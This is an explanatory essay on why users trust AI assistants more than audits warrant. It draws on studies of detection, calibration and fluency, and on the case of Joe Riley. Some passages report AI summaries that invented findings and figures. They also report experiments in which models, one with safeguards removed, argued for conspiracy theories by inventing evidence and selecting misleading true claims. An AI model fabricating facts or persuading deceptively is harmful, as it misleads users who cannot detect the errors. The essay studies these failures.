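# Why users' trust in the truthfulness of AI differs from audited error rates

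## Trust, reliance and error rates: what is being compared

People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Perplexity form an impression of how often the answers are true. Auditors measure this by putting a set of questions to an assistant, comparing each answer with a known standard and counting the failures. Users' impressions often differ from the audit results and tend to be more favorable. Researchers have offered several explanations, from users' ignorance of the subject to the auditors' choice of questions. Evaluating these explanations requires care with terms, because "trust" and "error rate" can each refer to several quantities that don't always change together.

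Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, was for a long time satisfied with Perplexity, a search engine that writes its answers with AI and cites sources for them. According to *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), the Star's reprint of a New York Times report, he looked up baseball game times with it, took its advice on his mortgage and had it summarise research papers. In 2024 doctors found that he had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, an often slow-moving cancer of the white blood cells, and he began asking Perplexity about that too. He became convinced that the disease had turned into a rare and more aggressive form, which the treatment his oncologist recommended would make worse. The oncologist saw no sign of this form in his blood tests or scans. Riley put off the treatment and texted his son Ben a paper that Perplexity had cited, with the comment "The evidence is crystal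 clear."

Ben Riley then carried out what amounts to a small audit by sending the Perplexity report to two experts whose research it cited. One of them, David Bond, could not recognise his own work in the summary and thought some of the percentages looked made up. Both experts advised Riley's father, Joe, to listen to his oncologist. Joe Riley started treatment some months later, by then very frail, and died in December 2025. In *The role of AI in the death of my father*, Ben Riley does not claim that AI killed his father, and thinks he might well have found other research to justify avoiding hospitals.

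Riley knew that AI tools make mistakes, and he often read the papers they cited. But a reader may not discover an error in a summary of leukaemia research for months, whereas a baseball fan soon finds out if a game time is wrong. One family's story cannot show how common this is. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found something similar in a controlled study of a model that is now old. Lay readers rated AI answers that physicians had marked as low in accuracy about as highly as answers written by doctors.

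### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Felt trust is a person's estimate or sense of how often an assistant's answers are true. Reliance is acting on an answer or adopting it, whatever the person says about trusting it. The distinction comes from research on people who work with machines. In that field, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), trust is an attitude toward an agent under uncertainty and reliance is a behavioural choice. Trustworthiness is how well the assistant actually performs. Heavy use of an assistant is therefore poor evidence that it is trustworthy.

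Overtrust is felt trust or reliance higher than the assistant's accuracy warrants, and undertrust is the reverse. In individual cases, accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance and rejecting a right one is under-reliance, in the usage that Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found across 22 experiments. They explain that simple agreement with the AI is a weak measure of reliance because a person who had already reached the same answer agrees without relying on the AI. Most of the experiments therefore had people answer first, see the AI's advice and then answer again. This lets the experimenter count how often people drop a wrong answer for right advice and how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice.

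### Why three measures of trust disagree

Researchers commonly measure trust with a rating scale, a confidence slider or a decision. The best-known rating scale is the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, which also has a three-item short form. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, reports that scores on both versions change when experimenters vary how trustworthy a system is, but cautions that a high or low score does not by itself show good judgment. With a slider, people state a probability or how confident they are in a particular answer. In a decision task, they choose whether to follow the system's advice.

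*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) collected all three from the same 123 students. Each student answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions, and students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the model disagreed with every student, on a question where that student had been especially unsure. The rating in the table is how likely students thought they would be to follow such advice in a real situation.

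| Assistant's record over four questions | Rating (1 to 7) | Shift in confidence toward its answer on the fifth | Students who adopted its answer on the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 48 points | 95% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 30 points | 80% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 19 points | 61% |

The students' ratings hardly differed between the perfect assistant and the one that was right half the time, but their slider responses differed by 18 points. Most students also followed an assistant on the fifth question after it had been wrong on all four earlier ones, even though they rated it low. Some of that is chance, since people so unsure of an answer might switch anyway, and Jones and colleagues put the chance rate at about 40% on average. The figures are also group averages, so they do not prove that the students who gave the low ratings were the ones who followed the assistant.

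Still, one person could easily produce all three results. On a rating scale, people sum up everything they remember of an assistant, and the units have no fixed meaning, so a 4 out of 7 doesn't mean they believe 57% of answers are true. A slider concerns one answer. A decision to rely on the assistant also depends on the person's alternatives. Someone who gives the assistant's answer a 40% chance of being right, and their own best guess 30%, is better off following the assistant even if they distrust it. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) did much the same. One called AI "terrible at math", but students still used it when they were stuck at two in the morning with nobody else to ask.

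Surveys of trust are an uncertain guide to what people will do with an AI's answer, because how closely stated trust matches behaviour seems to vary with the set-up. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they agreed with its advice, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in agreement unexplained. Even that figure is doubtful, because the correlations within the separate explanation conditions are negative. In *PaperTrail* (2026), people who trusted the model more edited its text less when they used an ordinary interface (a correlation of 0.57), but the link was not significant when the interface set out the evidence for each claim.

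### Counting errors

An audited error rate is the share of answers, or of claims within answers, that a systematic check against a known standard finds wrong. The two rates can differ widely, because a single false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. If each claim in a ten-claim answer independently has a 2% chance of being false, the answer has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of containing at least one error. In practice errors probably cluster, since one mistaken premise can spoil several sentences, and clustering lowers the rate per answer. An auditor could therefore honestly report either 2% or a figure not far below 18% for the same assistant.

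Audits of long answers often count whole answers rather than individual claims. In the medical audit described in CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, experts graded whole responses and found about half of them "problematic", a broader category than "false". Users cannot check every answer or every claim. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking.

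Abstention, where an assistant declines to answer or says that it does not know, complicates the count further. If an assistant gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 10, its error rate is 20% of all questions but 22% of those it answered. An assistant that declined every question would make no errors, so an error rate means little without the abstention rate. Abstention hardly affected the medical audit, which recorded only two refusals in 250 questions (BMJ, 2026).

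### Calibration and discrimination

A person's trust can fit an assistant's accuracy on average and still be useless for any single answer. Two measures keep these apart.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers to which someone gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, applied both to AI models and to the people reading their answers. One sorts the judgments into M groups by stated confidence and calculates

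ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |confₘ − accₘ|

where nₘ is the number of judgments in group m, N the total number, confₘ the average confidence in the group and accₘ the share of its answers that were right. Zero is perfect. Because the formula takes absolute differences, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Its measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

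Suppose Anna and Ben each rate their confidence in ten of an assistant's answers, eight right and two wrong. Anna gives every answer 80%. Her expected calibration error (ECE) is zero because her confidence matches the assistant's accuracy, but her area under the ROC curve (AUC) is only 0.5 because her ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Ben gives each right answer 60% and each wrong one 50%. His AUC is 1, but his ECE is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42, mostly because he badly undertrusts the right answers. Ben is better placed to avoid the errors, provided he realises how much his small differences in confidence mean.

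People often struggle to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, even when the share they accept is close to the share that is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of which were right, and paid them for judging correctly. Those who saw only the answer accepted 57.3% overall, including 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, with models from 2024 and earlier, people who read a model's ordinary explanations distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The model's internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

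If an assistant cannot tell its wrong answers from its right ones, it can avoid errors only by withholding many right answers too. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding over half of the right answers. If the assistant had answered 75 of 100 questions correctly, fewer than 38 of those correct answers would reach the user.

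### A simple model of the gap

A little arithmetic shows how a large gap can open without anybody being careless. The model is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Divide questions into types k. Let eₖ be the assistant's error rate on a type, vₖ that type's share of the audit and uₖ its share of what a particular user asks. Let dₖ be the detection rate, the share of errors of that type which the user notices, and aₖ the rate of false alarms, the share of right answers which the user takes for wrong. Then

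audited rate = Σₖ vₖ · eₖ

noticed rate = Σₖ uₖ · [eₖ · dₖ + (1 − eₖ) · aₖ]

Suppose an AI assistant errs on 2% of everyday questions and 30% of hard ones. Hard questions make up 80% of the auditors' test set, so they report an error rate of 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%. Only 10% of a user's questions are hard, so the error rate on her questions is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. If she notices half of the everyday errors and a tenth of the hard ones, and never mistakes a correct answer for an error, the rate she notices is 0.9 × 2% × 0.5 + 0.1 × 30% × 0.1 = 1.2%, about a twentieth of the audited rate. In a thousand questions, she catches twelve errors and misses thirty-six, of which twenty-seven are on hard questions.

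How much of the gap comes from the mix of questions and how much from poor detection depends on which is changed first. Changing the mix first lowers the rate from 24.4% to 4.8%, a factor of five, and leaves a factor of four for detection. Applying her detection rates to the audit's questions first lowers the rate to 2.6%, a factor of more than nine, and leaves only about two for the mix. The two causes overlap because the questions auditors favour are also the ones on which she is worst at spotting errors. She asks few of these questions, so she meets fewer errors but notices a larger share of them, a quarter compared with about a ninth on the audit's mix.

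False alarms can completely hide a user's failure to notice errors. If she wrongly suspected about 3.8% of the correct answers, she would suspect 4.8% of all the answers she receives, exactly the share that are wrong. Her impression of the error rate would look accurate, though three-quarters of her suspicions would fall on correct answers.

The model leaves out the step between the error rate users notice and the trust they feel. That trust also depends on expectations they get from advertising, friends and news reports. The model also assumes that auditors and users mean the same thing by an error.

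The four main explanations attribute the gap to different parts of the model. If users lack the knowledge to notice errors, dₖ is low, especially on hard questions. If they mistake good writing for accuracy, dₖ is lower than their knowledge would allow, because fluent answers don't prompt them to use that knowledge. If they see a selected sample and rarely learn which answers were wrong, uₖ is weighted toward questions the assistant handles well, and dₖ stays low because users rarely find out about errors later. If audits and impressions measure different things, the gap comes from vₖ, the auditors' choice of questions, and from what they count as an error in eₖ.

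## The view that users lack the knowledge to notice errors

People mostly ask an AI assistant about things they do not know. According to the first explanation, this alone is enough to produce the gap between users' trust and audited error rates. Readers notice errors by comparing an answer with what they already know, so they are least likely to notice them on the subjects they ask about. Even a careful, skeptical reader will miss a wrong percentage if she has no idea how often one form of leukaemia turns into another.

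In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts that, according to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change, written by people in community workshops in Manchester and Bristol, and nobody had measured their memory. The summary also gave the wrong year. Illingworth thinks nothing in the summary would have revealed the error if the paper had been somebody else's, and most people who ask for a summary have not read the paper.

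Illingworth adds that outright fabrications have since become much rarer in his own use, and that he now mostly finds overclaiming, such as a correlation reported as a cause. Overclaiming is harder to catch because the source is real, and the reader has to open it to see that it doesn't support the claim. Users could therefore notice that AI makes fewer errors while catching a smaller share of those that remain.

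### How a novice can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the problem to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a layman can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In Goldman's version, a novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other on a subject where he has no opinions he trusts. Goldman asks whether the novice can have good reason to believe one rather than the other without becoming an expert himself. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help, but a user of an AI assistant has only a poor version of each.

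| Kind of evidence | How it can help a novice | What a user of an AI assistant has |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One expert may rebut every point while the other leaves rebuttals unanswered | One side's case, usually with no opponent |
| Agreement from other experts | It adds support if they reached their views at least partly independently | Other assistants, whose makers trained them on much of the same text |
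| Appraisals by people able to judge, including credentials | They vouch for competence in the field | Test scores and audits, averaged over other people's questions |
| Interests and biases | They give a reason to discount what an expert says | The knowledge that a company is selling the product |
| Track records | Past success suggests real expertise | Memories of the answers that later proved right or wrong |

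Experts' arguments give novices limited help in judging who is right. Goldman calls a statement esoteric for a novice who lacks the knowledge to tell whether it is true, and exoteric for one who can tell. Most steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, so the novice usually has to judge the expert's performance instead. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who doesn't. Goldman warns that speed and polish are weaker signs, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. An AI assistant produces a smooth reply to any objection within seconds, whether or not its first answer was right, so neither its replies to objections nor their speed and polish are strong evidence that the answer was right.

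Many users would think of asking a second assistant. Goldman's analysis of agreement shows when this helps. Let H be a claim that two sources, X and Y, both assert. Hearing X should multiply the novice's odds on H by

P(X asserts H | H is true) / P(X asserts H | H is false)

and hearing Y as well should multiply them by a further

P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H is true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H is false).

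Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is less likely to agree when X is wrong. If Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether H is true or false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user asks two AI assistants the same question and gives the first one's answer an 80% chance of being right, which is odds of 4 to 1. The second assistant repeats 90% of the first one's right answers and, because the two share much of their training text, 60% of its wrong ones. If they agree, the odds are multiplied by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so her confidence should rise only to about 86%. If the second assistant repeated just 5% of the wrong answers, her confidence should rise to almost 99%. She sees two assistants agree in both cases and is unlikely to know which case she is in.

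Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, and he explains how someone without expertise can check one. Few people today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. A statement that novices can't check now (esoteric) can become one they can check later (exoteric). A novice who sees an astronomer proved right repeatedly can infer that she has some method, without learning what it is.

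This inference is weaker for an AI assistant. The astronomer predicts every eclipse by the same method, so past successes are good evidence about future predictions. Perplexity's baseball times gave Joe Riley little evidence of how well it could summarise leukaemia research. A user's record of an assistant is fullest for questions whose true answers the user soon learns, and the assistant is often unlikely to get those questions wrong.

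### Gell-Mann amnesia

Users do have good evidence about an assistant when they test it on their own subject, as Illingworth did by accident, but they may not use this evidence when they ask about other subjects. The novelist Michael Crichton described a similar problem among newspaper readers in 2002. A physicist sees that a story about physics has cause and effect backwards, then reads the foreign news as if it were reliable. Crichton called this "Gell-Mann amnesia" after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it.

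Crichton offered no data, and the behaviour is not always a mistake. A newspaper can have a weak science desk and excellent foreign correspondents. This reasoning applies less to an AI assistant, since the same model writes about both subjects, but an assistant's accuracy also varies between subjects. An expert also probably asks harder questions about her own field than about others. She should carry over some of her doubt to other subjects, but how much depends on how strongly errors in one subject predict errors in another, which few users could know.

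Gell-Mann amnesia only partly fits the view that ignorance explains the gap. It is consistent with the claim that people miss errors outside their own field. But the physicist in the story has just noticed errors in the newspaper's coverage of physics, and he still trusts the next page, on foreign affairs. Knowing more about foreign affairs would help him, but so would applying what he just learned about the newspaper's reliability.

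### Lay readers in medicine, law and programming

The experiments on lay readers mostly used models that are now old, but they give an idea of how low detection rates can be. For the medical study mentioned earlier, Shekar and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a site where doctors also reply. Four physicians graded the AI answers, placing 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy one. In the central experiment, 96 lay readers each judged ten answers without knowing who had written them.

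| Answers | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

If low-accuracy answers count as errors, the readers detected 13% of the errors and wrongly suspected 5% of the other answers. At those rates, they would have suspected about 8.5% of all 150 AI answers (0.44 × 13% + 0.56 × 5%), whereas the physicians faulted 44%. The choice of questions explains none of this roughly fivefold gap, because readers and physicians judged answers from the same set.

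The physicians' grades are an imperfect standard. "Maybe" votes could put an answer in the low-accuracy group, and the graders knew that AI had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians rate the AI's and the doctors' answers blind, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers much lower. Some of the 44% may therefore reflect the graders' dislike of AI, which would make the lay readers look worse than they were. The readers were also only imagining themselves as patients, and real patients might take more care.

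People who know nothing about the law may face the same difficulty. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed people in the UK short pieces of advice on 18 legal problems, some written by lawyers and some by OpenAI's ChatGPT using GPT-4o. One problem concerned a metal fence that the council had refused to allow. ChatGPT advised complying with the council and cited two planning acts. The lawyer said the fence needed no permission as long as it met certain requirements for height, not colour or material, unless the property was listed or in a protected area. A reader would need to know some planning law to choose between these answers, and each participant saw only one of them.

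Among the 50 participants who did not know who had written the advice, the average willingness to act on it was 7.23 out of 9 for ChatGPT's advice and 6.74 for the lawyers'. In a second experiment with 78 people, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. In a third, 110 people were slightly better than chance at telling the two kinds of advice apart, with an AUC of 0.59. But Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether the advice was correct. Their results show that lay people somewhat prefer ChatGPT's legal advice to lawyers', which would not be a mistake if ChatGPT's advice was as good.

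Programmers, by contrast, know something about what they are reading. In an early audit, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Twelve programmers who compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time, which is a lot for people reading about their own trade. Still, they caught it 61% of the time, far more than the 13% above, as one would expect if knowledge helps. However, the studies differ in almost everything else, and twelve people is a small sample.

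### True and false arguments

If readers could recognise errors unaided, an AI arguing for something true should persuade them more than one arguing for something false. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) gives reasons to expect this. A true account is consistent with itself and with what people have already observed, while someone defending a falsehood sooner or later has to hide a contradiction. But a dishonest speaker, unlike an honest one, is not limited by the facts and can choose whatever sounds most convincing.

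*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. They then discussed it by text with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated it again. A separate fact-check in the first three experiments classed 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

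The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference that was not significant. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. Among the newer models in the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 were slightly more persuasive when arguing for the theories, while Gemini 3 Pro was slightly more persuasive when arguing against them. Costello and colleagues conclude that "people cannot audit veracity mid-conversation".

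Very large changes of mind, however, were more common in the direction of the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a conversation against it. After a conversation in favour, the share rose by only about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not quite significant. It did not rise significantly with Gemini.

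The remaining exceptions came from the models' behaviour. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in raising belief in the theories dropped to 4.6 points, while its effect in lowering belief stayed at 11. Some of the drop occurred because the model often argued the other side. GPT-5.2 mostly argued the other side even without that instruction, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points when the model was supposed to raise it. A model like that gives users some protection that doesn't depend on their own ability to notice errors.

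A lack of advantage for the truth is weaker evidence of low detection than it looks. Readers might spot some of the falsehoods and still end up equally persuaded, because the lying model has better material to choose from. Two further results suggest that they missed a good deal. In conversations where the truthful GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it achieved only 64% of the standard model's effect, so freedom to invent evidence made the model more persuasive. It would have helped much less if people had caught the inventions. And when another AI model went through the false claims afterwards and rebutted them, participants in the first experiment dropped 19.2 points, to below where they had started. They seem to have been willing to give up the false claims once they knew which ones they were. (The correction was also an AI arguing one side, so some of the drop may show only that such conversations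 move people.)

A reader who caught every false statement could still be misled. Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. When the model argued for a conspiracy theory in these conversations, belief in it still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context. An auditor who counts only false claims would pass many of these answers.

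The participants in these experiments were undecided about the matters they discussed, and they had short conversations with models that were trying to persuade them. Ordinary assistants do not usually set out to mislead. However, paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to stop them from being misled. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants could earn more by answering accurately, but two models that were trying to mislead them still lowered their accuracy by 15.1 and 17.5 percentage points compared with a control group.

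Knowledge may still help. Across four experiments with reasoning questions, Jones and colleagues found that arguments for right answers beat arguments for wrong ones only when people had been very confident of their own answer beforehand. Confidence is not the same as knowledge, since some of these people were confident in wrong answers. Still, the result roughly fits the ignorance view's prediction that the truth has an advantage only with readers who already have something to compare it with.

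### Why don't novices withhold trust?

Users' lack of knowledge explains why they miss errors, but not why they trust the answers. A user who knows she can't judge medical advice could trust it less. If she has heard that an assistant gets 30% of such questions wrong, she can give every answer a 70% chance of being right. Like Anna in the earlier example, she could not tell the right answers from the wrong ones, but on average she would not overtrust the assistant.

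Something further must therefore turn missed errors into overtrust. One possibility is that people treat finding no error as evidence that there is none. It is evidence, but only to the extent that they would have noticed one. With an error rate e, a detection rate d and no false alarms, the chance that an answer is wrong when the reader has noticed nothing amiss is

e(1 − d) / (1 − e·d).

If 30% of an AI's answers are wrong and a reader notices one error in ten, an answer that looks fine to her still has a 27.8% chance of being wrong, only slightly below the 30% she started with. If she believes she notices nine errors in ten, she will put the chance at about 4%. On this account, readers trust AI too much because they overestimate the share of errors they notice, and a reader who knew she missed most errors would be fairly safe.

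There is some indirect evidence that people misjudge themselves in this way. In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues asked lay readers whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. The readers were right about half the time, no better than chance, yet their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Identifying who wrote an answer is a different task from judging whether it is true, so this result only suggests that readers would be just as overconfident about noticing errors.

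People may also believe what they are told by default. The philosopher Tyler Burge, whom Goldman discusses, holds that people are entitled to accept what others present as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman suggests that children could learn such a habit from experience, because adults mostly talk to small children about things they can both see, such as a cat or a toy, and the children find that speakers tend to know what they are talking about. An AI assistant answers nearly every question fluently, including those it is likely to get wrong, so a habit that works well with people who mostly stick to what they know could lead users to trust the assistant too much.

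Telling people that an answer comes from AI doesn't seem to make them trust it less. In the first experiment by Schneiders and colleagues, half of the participants knew which advice ChatGPT had written. Their willingness to act on it averaged 7.42 out of 9, no lower than among those who didn't know. Shekar and colleagues also found that source labels had little effect on most ratings, although readers trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when these were labeled as a doctor's.

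People's trust also depends on who is advising them, even when they know equally little about the question. In the last of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, perhaps partly because the AI argued better. In a version where nobody told participants the right answers, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and one that was always right 38%, so the conversations alone did not lead them to trust the better adviser more.

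Readers who can't check an answer's content may judge it by its form instead. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) saw something like this in *Plausibility as Failure*, a study in which people rated answers from several AI models over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well formed.

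## The view that well-written answers are taken for accurate ones

An AI assistant usually writes clear, grammatical, well-ordered prose, whether or not its answer is true. On this view, readers take good writing as a sign of accuracy, so even people who know the subject may miss errors.

### From ease to belief

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person reads and understands a statement. Psychologists think it affects belief in three steps. First, a feature such as clear print or familiar wording makes a statement easy to process. The reader then feels this ease, usually without knowing where it comes from. Finally, with no better guide, the reader takes the feeling as a sign that the statement is probably true. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, add that people seem unable to separate the possible sources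 of the feeling. Ease has much the same effect on belief whether it comes from having seen the sentence before or from a good typeface.

Readers are tempted to judge a claim by how easily it reads because checking it properly takes work. According to Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, people judging a claim consider whether it fits what else they know, is consistent and plausible, is supported by evidence, is accepted by others and comes from a credible source. A claim that meets these criteria will often read smoothly too, because readers stumble over claims that contradict what they know, and widely accepted claims are likely to sound familiar.

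*Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) reported the founding experiment on what psychologists now call the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a statement increases people's belief in it. In three sessions, two weeks apart, students rated how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of these repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the others did not change. Belief rose for false statements as well as true ones. One of the false statements was that the capybara, which is a rodent, is the largest marsupial.

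The students probably didn't favour repeated statements only because they remembered hearing them before. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 1992 experiment in which participants heard some statements in a man's voice and some in a woman's, and the experimenters told them that everything one of the voices said was false. Later, the participants were still more likely to accept statements from that voice than statements they had never heard. They had apparently forgotten who said what, but the statements still felt familiar.

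In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, without repeating any. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often, although colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

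Wording, like print, can make a claim seem truer. In another experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, people found "Birds of a feather flock together" truer than a version in which the birds "flock conjointly". Zhang and Schwarz (2020) proposed that a claim should also gain credibility when its words often occur together in ordinary language. If they are right, AI text may seem more credible, because a language model learns to write by predicting likely next words and so tends to produce familiar combinations.

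### How well the effects have held up

Repetition has the strongest evidence of an effect on belief. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, cite a meta-analysis that puts the average effect at 0.53 standard deviations, which is medium-sized. In their first experiment, 51 people saw trivia statements up to nine times and, a week later, rated how true these and some new statements seemed. The average rating was 4.49 out of 6 for the repeated statements and 3.76 for the new ones. A second experiment showed statements up to 27 times. In both experiments, belief kept rising with repetition, but by less each time, and the largest rise came when people saw a statement for the second time.

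The effect of legibility is much smaller, at about 0.13 standard deviations in Reber and Schwarz's experiment. Later experiments have had mixed results in testing the finding that people believe speakers less when their accents make them harder to understand. Researchers also once thought that hard-to-read type made people reason more carefully, but when others pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, the type made no difference to how many problems people solved.

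Even when repetition makes a statement seem truer, the feeling of ease may not be the only cause. *Truth by Repetition … without repetition* discusses why merely telling people that a statement has been repeated also affects how true they judge it to be. They may reason that an often-repeated claim probably has some truth to it.

Ease of reading also seems to affect judged truth most when it is surprising. Reber and Unkelbach report that fluency had an especially strong effect when an easy statement followed a run of harder ones. Hassan and Barber mixed old and new statements in one list for the same reason. This makes it harder to explain trust in AI by fluency alone, because an assistant's answers are nearly all easy to read and a regular user may stop noticing. The contrast that matters may be with other things the user reads, such as a hospital leaflet or an argument on a forum, but the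 classic experiments don't settle that.

An effect as small as the one Reber and Schwarz found could hardly explain why lay readers suspected 8.5% of medical answers when physicians found fault with 44%. The case that readers take well-written answers for accurate ones therefore depends largely on experiments with AI answers, in which "good writing" includes length, a confident tone and friendliness as well as ease of reading.

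### When polish is evidence

Trusting a well-written statement is not always a mistake. Reber and Unkelbach defend the habit with Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that a fluent statement is true as

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) · P(true) / [P(fluent | true) · P(true) + P(fluent | false) · P(false)].

Reber and Unkelbach consider statements that a person has met before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. The two fluency terms then cancel, leaving P(true), the share of true statements among those the person has met. If most of what people hear is true, they do better than chance by believing what feels familiar. Reber and Unkelbach think this is likely, partly because speakers usually say what they believe, and partly because a fact has one true version and many false ones, so the true version should come up more often.

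Judging accuracy by fluency helps only if true statements are fluent more often than false ones. If both are equally fluent, fluency cannot help anyone tell them apart.

When people wrote the answers, the well-written ones probably were accurate. Someone who writes a smooth, detailed page about leukaemia has usually read a lot about it, while someone who hasn't tends to be vague or muddled, or gives up. If, for example, 70% of people's written answers on a subject are right, and 80% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones are well written, then a well-written answer has an 82% chance of being right (0.56 / 0.68) and a badly written one has a 44% chance. It is therefore sensible to consider how well a person's answer is written, even though confident frauds have always existed.

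If these people are replaced with an AI assistant that is also right 70% of the time but always writes well, the quality of the writing no longer helps a reader tell which answers are right. Each answer has a 70% chance of being right, but a reader who keeps the old habit will put the chance at 82%, which is 12 points too high. She can make this mistake without being careless or gullible, because the habit worked on human authors and the assistant's prose doesn't get worse when it doesn't know the answer.

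Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has selected an answer, it generates the words that best fit that answer, so its explanation sounds assertive even when the answer was little better than a guess. Training on human ratings may make this worse if raters prefer long, detailed explanations.

### How readers misjudge a model's confidence

A model's probabilities, which users do not normally see, often indicate that an answer may be wrong when its wording does not. In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of this information reaches readers. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the answer it chose. For trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o mini whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability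 it assigned to "true".

Each model then explained its answers. One question described a moving cart that hits a lighter one and sticks to it, and asked what the two carts have in common immediately afterwards. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity" and gave a paragraph on the conservation of momentum. Across two experiments, 301 native English speakers in the United States each saw 40 answers with such explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The first experiment used the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded.

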